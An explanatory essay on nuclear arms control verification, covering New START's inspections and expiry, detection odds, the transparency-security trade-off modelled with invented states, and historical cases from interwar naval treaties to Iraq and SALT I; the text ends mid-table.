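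Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage and repair sites that held only non-deployed ones. In a Type One inspection at a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect their design. The hosts had to give a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false figure risked being discovered.

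Under New START, either side could take a complaint to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. American and Russian negotiators have included such bodies in their treaties since 1972. They can discuss a problem without being able to settle it. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the United States had permanently converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers so they couldn't carry nuclear weapons. The treaty obliged the United States to demonstrate its methods if Russia questioned them, but did not let Russia insist on different ones. The United States maintained that its methods were sufficient, and the complaint was still open in 2019.

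When the two governments judge compliance, some of the evidence will still be ambiguous, and parts of the treaty may be too. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* therefore calls the final evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Political leaders decide whether doubtful conduct amounts to a violation and whether it matters.

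A government that believes a rival has broken a treaty can ask for an explanation, change its own forces to cancel out the advantage, or leave the treaty, which under New START required three months' notice. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the usual punishment is to stop complying as well, generally by withdrawing. This ends the restraint that the injured side wanted. Governments have sometimes been more patient. When the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, the United States protested but stayed in the treaty and negotiated new agreements in the meantime. The Soviet government dealt with the violation only in 1989.

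### What remained after the inspections stopped

For most of its first decade, New START ran almost routinely. Both sides used their full quota of inspections every year through 2018, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that its own lacked equal access to the United States. That November, it called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. On 31 January 2023, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance.

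Three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that his condition for reversing the suspension was that the United States end its support for Ukraine, a demand unrelated to how warheads were counted. Russia stopped sending data and notices on 28 February but promised to keep to the limits. The United States, which considered the suspension legally invalid, made the same promise. In response, it withheld its own data from March, and from June it also withheld notices, missile test data and access for Russian inspectors. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* describes the June measures as reversible, but Russia did not resume its participation.

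The two governments were now keeping to limits that they could check only from outside. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have gone slightly over at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

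This assessment rested on national technical means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Satellites and other intelligence could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. They may also have seemed more capable than they were, because American analysts could still compare new images with years of Russian declarations and inspection reports, which become less useful as missiles move and new ones enter service. The State Department conceded that even resumed inspections and fresh data would have left some doubt about the exact number of warheads.

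New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that a few days later the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

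That arrangement resembles the nuclear test moratorium that ended in 1961. Breakout could be fairly quick. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading spare warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but its submarines would take many months. Without notifications or inspectors, each side would have to detect the other's preparations on its own.

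### How much detection is enough

Inspectors visit only a sample of sites, so they may miss a violation in any given year. In an illustration using the two invented neighbours, Arden and Borva, Borva has 60 declared sites and hides a violation at one of them. Arden's inspectors visit 18 different sites each year, chosen at random, and always recognise a violation at a site they visit. Their chance of finding it in one year is 18 in 60, or 30 per cent. If the violation stays where it is and they draw a new sample every year, their chance of missing it three years running is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so their chance of finding it within three years is about 66 per cent.

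Arden could raise this to 90 per cent by never visiting a site twice, since its inspectors would cover 54 of the 60 sites in three years. But if Borva worked out the pattern, it would know that a site was safe from further inspection once the inspectors had left. Choosing sites at random covers fewer of them, but any site could be inspected again.

New START inspectors had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 sites across four countries under START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On paper, this improved their odds of detecting a violation, but they could visit only currently or formerly declared sites. If Russia had kept a missile elsewhere, American intelligence would have had to find it.

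The warhead counts worked best against large violations. If inspectors examine ten missiles a year, picked at random from a big force, and one missile in twenty carries extra warheads, they have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one that does. If half the missiles carry extra warheads, the chance is about 99.9 per cent. Inspectors can therefore miss a little cheating for years but would probably catch a rapid build-up.

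Verification may deter cheating even when detection is far from certain, because a state tempted to cheat has to weigh the gain from success against the loss from being caught. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile on average only if the gain is more than about 43 per cent of the loss. At 66 per cent, the gain has to be nearly twice the loss. Borva would also have to make its notices, its inspection briefings and whatever Arden's satellites could see fit the same lie, and a mistake in any of them could expose it.

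Arden can also deter cheating by reducing what Borva would gain from it. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, made this argument in 2010 when he told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START. The administration reasoned that the United States could add many warheads to its own missiles, submarines and bombers if Russia tried to shift the balance.

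It is hard to prove that New START's inspections deterred cheating. The United States raised no public doubts about Russian compliance in the treaty's first years, which is consistent with deterrence, but Russia may never have wanted to cheat. It declared 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty entered into force, so it was already under the limit seven years before the deadline. Critics of the treaty argued that Russia was retiring old missiles and would have reduced its forces anyway. The inspections did give the United States assurance, whether or not they changed Russian behaviour.

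### Scoring 31 agreements

Most agreements provide for much less checking than New START did. A team scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 at a two-day research sprint held in April 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether states build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons.

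The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. The next two, each weighted 1.5, are whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The team gave less weight to the independence of the inspectors and to provisions on national technical means, which it considered supporting features. Users of the online version can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

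| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
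| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the relation between danger and verification is loose. Biological weapons are among the most dangerous in the table, yet they have one of the lowest scores. The Open Skies Treaty, which limits no weapons, scored above the average for the high-risk group. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The two superpowers could each demand thorough inspections and had similar reasons to want them, while treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks. This explanation is plausible, but the scores can't test it because none of the six variables measures political conditions.

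The index is a quick exercise, and its two decimal places make it look more exact than it is. Four people chose the weights and coded the treaties. Some results are odd. For example, the Antarctic Treaty scores less than a third as high as New START, even though it lets its main members send observers to any part of the continent at any time, which is about as much access as a treaty can give.

The scores also describe treaties as written. New START's provisions were the same in 2024, when no inspections took place, as in 2012, when both sides used their full inspection quota. Adding verification measures also doesn't always improve verification. Negotiators dropped some START I measures from New START, including permanent American monitors outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, partly because the new limits made them less necessary. An index that rewards the number of mechanisms tends to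 count this as a loss. It is useful for comparing how ambitious treaties are, but a government can't use it to determine whether a particular treaty's measures would detect the violations it fears.

### Why "adequate" is a political judgement

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The Soviet side also worried about espionage.

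The two governments couldn't use science to choose between three and seven inspections. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first. But neither government could calculate how high the odds needed to be, or how much a single hidden test would matter.

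The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have saved the comprehensive ban. Instead, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that summer, which banned only the tests they could detect without entering each other's territory and left underground tests legal.

Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, uses such disputes to explain what "adequate" means. In Daley's summary, she accepts that technical evidence about the limits of instruments, the rate of false alarms and the drawbacks of cheating narrows the argument. But politicians still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some use honest uncertainty for other purposes. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a state might be able to muffle an underground explosion but not how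 well this would work. Supporters and opponents of a ban both used real science, but neither could derive from it a standard for how much risk to accept. Opponents assumed that muffling would work very well and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

In 2010 the Senate debated whether New START could be verified. Critics thought it could not, or at least that its verification was weaker than START I's, because it gave up the monitors at Votkinsk and the exchange of data from every missile test. Supporters answered that the new limits required less information. They also compared the treaty with having none, since American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base since START I expired in December 2009. Both sides could be right about the facts because they were comparing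 New START with different alternatives. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

American governments have tried to make the standard more definite by calling a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. This is a sensible test because it requires them to detect dangerous violations, not every violation. Someone still has to decide which violations are significant and how long a response would take. Technical work can help with parts of that decision. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By the end, negotiators had less reason to argue about what seismographs could detect, though they still had to agree on how much detection they needed.

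How strict verification must be depends partly on how much damage an undetected violation could do. In 2024, ten hidden warheads would have added less than 1 per cent to a force of 1,550, and the United States could accept that much uncertainty. If each side had only 20 warheads, ten hidden ones would increase one side's force by half.

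## Why inspection can endanger the inspected state

More inspections can detect smaller violations, but inspectors also learn things unrelated to the treaty. An officer who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is guarded, what else it holds and how well its crews work, all of which her government could use in a war. Negotiators therefore face a transparency-security trade-off between showing enough to prove compliance and hiding enough to stay safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

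Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals who both arm often end up no safer than before. The usual explanation for why they arm anyway is that each side fears secret cheating. That fear doesn't explain why states so often refuse inspections, which would let a state that isn't cheating prove it.

### One state monitors, the other might arm

Arden and Borva can again stand in for the two states in the model. Arden monitors, and Borva might arm. They bargain over a dispute, such as a border, in repeated rounds:

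1. Arden either offers Borva a settlement or takes a costly step against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. Borva chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If Borva accepts, it chooses whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs money and may fail.
4. Before the next round, Arden may find out that Borva invested. Its chances are better if Borva is open, because otherwise it has only its own spies and satellites.

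If Arden takes the costly step or Borva rejects the offer, the bargaining ends in war or an arms race. Openness also affects the outcome of that conflict, because Arden does better, and Borva worse, if Arden has been able to inspect Borva first.

Without a deal, Borva arms and stays closed. It stays closed to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, not to hide the arming. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that Arden already knows Borva is arming.

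In the deal, Borva does not arm, and in return Arden offers it better terms. The transparency requirement is that Arden must be likely enough to detect cheating that Borva would rather comply. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that Arden would rather attack or out-arm Borva than keep the deal. Arden may promise not to exploit what it learns, but it can't bind itself to that promise.

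The transparency requirement can be written as an inequality. Borva complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is Borva's expected profit from cheating. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to Borva than being punished. The left-hand side is its expected loss. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict and arming, and Arden can use it to reward compliance. Borva loses that reward if its weapons succeed, since everyone then knows about them, or if they fail and Arden detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts later rounds. A more decisive weapon raises G, so Arden needs a higher τ. This is why a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

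Coe and Vaynman derive three corollaries:

- If Arden's own intelligence is good enough, given how tempting it is for Borva to cheat, the two can make a deal without inspections.
- If monitoring gave Arden no advantage in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.
- If Arden's own intelligence falls short and inspections do expose secrets, a deal is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

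Surprisingly, the second corollary holds even if Borva could build a decisive weapon quickly and Arden could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, Arden would see Borva start and would then be in the same position as if there had never been a deal, except that both would have saved money in the meantime. This reasoning assumes that the deal doesn't slow Arden's response. A real state that closed its production lines and let its engineers go might respond more slowly than one that had kept arming, so breakout could still worry it even under perfect monitoring.

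Inspections that pose no security risk are also hard to find. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats the trade-off as present in every agreement with monitoring, varying only in severity. The corollary is still useful because it shows that fear of cheating prevents a deal only when the inspections that would remove the fear are themselves dangerous.

In an extended version of the model, both states can arm and monitor. The results are similar, and a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out a deal.

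### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the model. Borva gains 3 if it cheats unseen and loses 7 if Arden catches it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 3(1 − p) − 7p on average, or 3 − 10p. This is negative once p exceeds 30 per cent, so Arden needs enough monitoring to give at least that chance of detection if it is to deter Borva.

The deal is worth 2 to Borva, before counting what inspectors might learn. Suppose exposure rises in proportion to detection, so that monitoring with a 50 per cent chance of catching Borva harms it half as much as full exposure would. Borva accepts monitoring until the harm from exposure equals the value of the deal.

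| Cost of full exposure | Most monitoring Borva accepts | Monitoring Arden needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 ÷ 4 = 50 per cent | Above 30 per cent | A deal exists |
| 10 | 2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent | Above 30 per cent | No deal exists |

Borva may not want to cheat in either case, but when the harm from full exposure is 10, it still rejects the inspections that would prove its good faith.

Better inspection procedures or better satellites could save the deal. If inspectors used methods that reduced the harm of full exposure from 10 to 6, Borva would accept monitoring up to 33 per cent, which is just enough. If Arden had a 35 per cent chance of detecting a violation from orbit, it wouldn't need to send inspectors.

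In the example, Borva simply adds up the harm from exposure. In the full model, that harm comes from what Arden might do with the information, so it depends on both Arden's hostility and what the inspectors see.

The trade-off is also worse for some limits than for others. Verifying a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Verifying a ban on assembling bombs from that material would be much more intrusive, because a state could do the work quickly at any of its military bases and pass off the tests as ordinary explosives work. The trade-off also depends on the inspected state, because inspections reveal less new information about a country with a free press and privately owned factories than about one where the army runs the factories and the government hides the state of the economy.

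### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors, first under a commission called UNSCOM. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq did not have.

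American intelligence couldn't settle the question from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war. Afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing, and these threatened Saddam personally. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security. Captured recordings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would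 endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This mistake couldn't happen in the model, where both states know everything about each other except whether Borva is arming. In practice, a government that refuses inspectors to protect its secrets looks the same as one that refuses them to hide a violation. The trade-off can make an innocent state look guilty as well as prevent a deal.

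Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains Iraq's conduct differently. Admitting more about its weapons made sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling the subordinates carrying out its decisions. Both explanations may be right. But if disclosure brought no relief, Iraq had little reason to cooperate even with harmless inspections. That weakens Coe and Vaynman's claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war.

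### Battleships and armies between the wars

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. Inspections were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies couldn't detect a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered.

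The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army rapidly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Foreign inspectors could have dealt with this. The Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the supervision worked.

Britain didn't want inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered this acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. A minister called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French that this promise was worth very little. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

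The contrast between ships and armies is strong evidence for the theory, since the same governments were negotiating in the same years. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference transcripts and British cabinet papers for an alternative explanation, that the governments chose to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. They also cite the historian E. H. Carr's account of later negotiations, in which each state argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. The British case doesn't fit the model perfectly, because inspections can damage an alliance as well as a defence, and Britain was more afraid that France would stop relying on it than that France would exploit its weakness.

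### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate said that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It also assessed which side would learn more from the inspections.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately worried that inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse, since a freeze would have kept it behind.

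Eight years later the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile launchers without any inspections. Washington had dropped its demand for inspections because it was now confident in its satellites. Analysts could reliably count silos and submarines from satellite images, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited the launchers. This is an example of the first corollary, though the Soviet Union had also caught up by then, which made equal limits easier to accept.

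### What selected cases can prove

These cases show that the trade-off is real and that officials thought about it in roughly the terms of the model, but not how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose periods that differ widely in the weapons and states involved, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may have caused much less of that spending, since the figure measures only how large the arms races were.

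It is also hard to measure how severe a trade-off was without knowing how the talks ended. Part of the evidence is what governments said about espionage, and governments don't always mean what they say. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was sure Moscow would refuse and take the blame. Internal Soviet records are scarcer than American ones, so the evidence on Soviet fears is thinner.

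Looking at every kind of weapon can help reduce the problem of selection. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) did this for 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, dividing some into periods for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, they assessed how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is in wide use.

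| Technology | Military use easy to recognise? | In wide use? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, with various kinds of verification |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Limits, with intrusive inspections |
| Ships | Yes | Yes | Limits, without inspections |
| Satellites and spacecraft since 1970 | No | Yes | Repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons, but no new agreement |

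The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industry and from most of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. When West Germany discussed nuclear inspections with the United States in 1967, it worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal its nuclear technology, but it didn't mention any wider military danger.

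Spacecraft are in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where both problems are severe. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a full ban would need inspections, which could reveal too much about American space systems. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

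Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. This is broader evidence than three chosen periods provide, but they did the rating themselves, and the dead zone contains only five episodes. One of these is motor vehicles, for which they record no agreement and no serious attempt at one, so it provides little evidence about why negotiations fail. Another is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states did sign, but without any means of verification.

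They also explain SALT I differently. American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for missiles and for space flights. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in silos and launched larger, different rockets into space, so analysts could tell them apart. Satellites also improved in the same decade, so this case alone doesn't show how much each change mattered. Either way, the United States could check the agreement from outside.

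### The rival explanation from domestic politics

An older view is that governments fail to agree on verification mainly for political reasons. SIPRI argued in 1985 that monitoring technology had solved many problems and that the most serious remaining ones were political. Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates supports this view, since some opponents used honest scientific doubt to block a treaty they disliked anyway.

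Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely and how dangerous cheating would be. If inspections posed no security risk, a president could end the argument by giving the hawks all the inspections they asked for. They argue that domestic politics is difficult because this risk prevents leaders from doing that. An American dispute over the planned ban on chemical weapons supports their view. In 1984, the Defense Department wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to every military and government-owned site. The State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States could not accept such access to its own sites.

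This reply works for sceptics who would accept a treaty they could verify, but not for those who oppose any limit and ask for more inspections because they expect the other side to refuse. It also doesn't address officials who resist inspections to protect themselves. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power. Inspections would have embarrassed the generals without weakening the country much.

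In her later work, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make an agreement more likely, because it casts doubt on earlier assumptions about that state's intentions. The risk of revealing secrets remains part of her account, but it can't easily explain why states accept that risk in one year and not in another.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear. Finding a way to break the loop may therefore matter more than deciding which explanation is right. An outside inspectorate could help if it reported only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust that it was impartial and that no foreign agency had infiltrated it, and UNSCOM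 did not have that trust.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets and that Iran might have refused a deal that required such access.

### Whether confidence-building measures escape the trade-off

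Confidence-building measures reveal much less than inspections do, because each government decides what to disclose. This also lets it leave things out or lie, as the Soviet Union did in its biological weapons returns. In the simplified example, a yearly data exchange might give Arden a 5 per cent chance of catching Borva. Borva could accept that even if its loss from full exposure were 10, but Arden needs a 30 per cent chance.

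CBMs do not avoid the trade-off entirely either. China has refused a launch-notice agreement with the United States partly because it thinks the notices would help American intelligence. The Vienna Document's force lists and evaluation visits are closer to inspection and carry some of the same risk.

Rules of conduct are the exception because violations happen in front of the other side, so detection is close to certain and exposes nothing. A captain can tell that a Russian aircraft has made a mock attack on his ship without access to a Russian shipyard. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states use these rules to manage behaviour when they can't verify limits on a technology, and they expect artificial intelligence to be such a case. They accept that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. In 2020, India easily saw that China had massed troops in Ladakh, but only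 once the troops were in place.

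## Whether verification presupposes trust

The transparency-security trade-off can prevent a deal that both governments want. The strategist Colin Gray doubted that real enemies ever want one badly enough to reach it. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that hostility makes arms control both desirable and unattainable. If he was right, rivals accept inspections only after their rivalry has faded, and verification can't restrain states that still mean each other harm.

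### The paradox of arms control

Applied to verification, Gray's argument has four steps:

1. Rivals need arms control because they are hostile.
2. Hostility is also why they arm, so they won't limit weapons they may need or let enemy inspectors look closely at them.
3. They therefore accept serious, verified limits only once the hostility has eased.
4. By then neither side has much to fear, so the limits hardly matter.

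*On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020) quotes Gray's conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" and gives the history behind it. The United States spent decades trying to steer Soviet forces towards what it considered a stable balance. It had little success until the Soviet Union was collapsing, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with arms control, and the effort stalled again when relations with Russia worsened. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, also thought that the political relationship had driven the success or failure of arms control far more than arms control had driven the relationship.

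In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies the argument to the present. He contends that Russia and China are arming to displace the United States as the leading power, so they have no reason to give up those arms for a stability that preserves American leadership. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that hostile governments use negotiations to restrict the American programmes they fear most, and ignore treaties that become inconvenient. All three writers publish through the National Institute for Public Policy, which Payne co-founded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

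Hostility is only part of the reason rivals need arms control. Two governments can also want to avoid the costs of an arms race, even if neither plans to attack. In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to Kosygin that if each country matched the other's new missiles and missile defences, both would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the SALT agreements to this letter.

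The weakest step in Gray's argument is the claim that hostile states won't grant access. Russia went on accepting New START inspections for six years after it annexed Crimea, until the pandemic interrupted them. Iran and the United States had no diplomatic relations in 2015, when Iran agreed to intrusive inspections of its nuclear plants, and the American secretary of state said that nothing in the deal depended on trust. Iran was under heavy sanctions and kept its military bases largely closed, so a sceptic can reply that hostile states grant only limited access, and only in return for something, but that is much weaker than the claim Gray needs.

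The third step, that rivals reach agreement only after hostility eases, fits much of the Cold War but is hard to test fairly. If the only evidence that two states had become less hostile is that they signed a treaty, no treaty could count against the argument. A fair test has to measure hostility before anyone knows whether the talks succeeded.

The last step depends on relations staying good after the signing. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, while they were deliberately trying to improve relations, and its inspections were more valuable after 2014 than at the time of signing. A treaty that looks unnecessary in a calm year can be very useful later, when the same governments could no longer negotiate it.

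### Motives, secrets and shared interest

Sceptics and supporters of arms control often argue about "trust" without saying what a state is supposed to trust. Verification might depend on believing that the rival has good motives, or that its inspectors won't misuse what they learn. Or it might depend only on both states having something to gain from a deal.

Verification can work without trust in the rival's motives. Perry (1977) observed in *The Faces of Verification* that states leave verification out of an agreement when they trust each other enough, or when violations would be obvious or unimportant. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed warheads, had no verification provisions of its own. Senator Wayne Allard praised the omission during the Senate debate in 2003. In remarks the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later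 collected, he said Cold War provisions had rested on distrust, whereas this treaty rested on "trust and friendship".

In a 1980s poll cited in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, 65 per cent of American respondents did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. The Senate nevertheless approved the INF Treaty in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, describes arms agreements as inherently "permeated with distrust", because they have to deter states that would cheat and reassure those that wouldn't.

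Verification can work without belief in a rival's good faith, but only if a government lets evidence of compliance change its mind. Some officials in President Reagan's first term assumed that the Soviet Union must be cheating because it was a communist state, and that any apparent compliance was a disguise. Allan Krass, a specialist in verification, wrote in 1985 that on these assumptions verification could lead only to demands for more verification.

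Trust in the inspectors is harder to do without. Negotiators can reduce the need for it through procedures, such as the covers that hid warhead designs under New START, but the inspected state still has to risk exposing whatever the procedures fail to hide. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, define trust as a willingness to accept this kind of vulnerability, and argue that intrusive verification depends on it. Their point is a good one, but it concerns the fear that a rival will exploit inspections, not the fear that it will cheat. A Soviet leader could believe that Washington wouldn't use inspections to harm his country and still want to count American missiles.

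Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the details of verification matter only once both sides are open to a bargain in principle, and doubts that today's great powers are. The Cuban missile crisis showed Cold War leaders how dangerous failure could be, and their successors have had no comparable scare. Each government also worries that if it looks eager, the other will demand political concessions. Weisiger suggests that this helps explain China's use of the hotline, since the more Washington values an answer, the more Beijing can signal by withholding one.

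Trachtenberg's case is therefore strongest as a claim about interests. If China wants a larger arsenal because it expects to need one in a war over Taiwan, better inspection procedures won't change its mind. But his evidence is mostly about broad ambitions, and a state that wants to overturn the international order may still want to avoid paying for a particular weapon or facing a rival that has it. The Soviet Union, for example, had sweeping ambitions and still signed the INF Treaty.

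### The uncertain middle

Vaynman offers a different account, in which agreement between rivals depends on how likely a government thinks it is that its rival is strongly tempted to break a deal. A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent expects cooperation, one that puts it at 90 per cent expects betrayal, and one that puts it at 50 per cent can't tell which to expect.

Governments that expect a rival to cooperate can hold back without a treaty and save the cost of monitoring, while those that expect betrayal see nothing worth signing. An agreement becomes more likely as either group grows less certain and moves towards what Vaynman calls the "uncertain middle", but the kind of agreement depends on what they expected before. States that used to expect cooperation hedge by writing down what they had left informal and adding light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that used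 to expect betrayal risk a deal because it might now work, but only with intensive monitoring in case it doesn't.

An example with invented numbers for Arden and Borva shows why the two paths differ. A deal that Borva keeps is worth 10 to Arden. If Borva is strongly tempted, it cheats, and Arden loses 15 without monitoring, 8 with yearly reports and nothing with intensive inspections, which catch Borva in time. Either way, reports lower Arden's payoff by 1 and inspections lower it by 4, partly because Arden reveals secrets when Borva inspects it in return.

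| Chance that Borva is strongly tempted | No monitoring | Reports | Inspections | Arden's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5 | Informal restraint |
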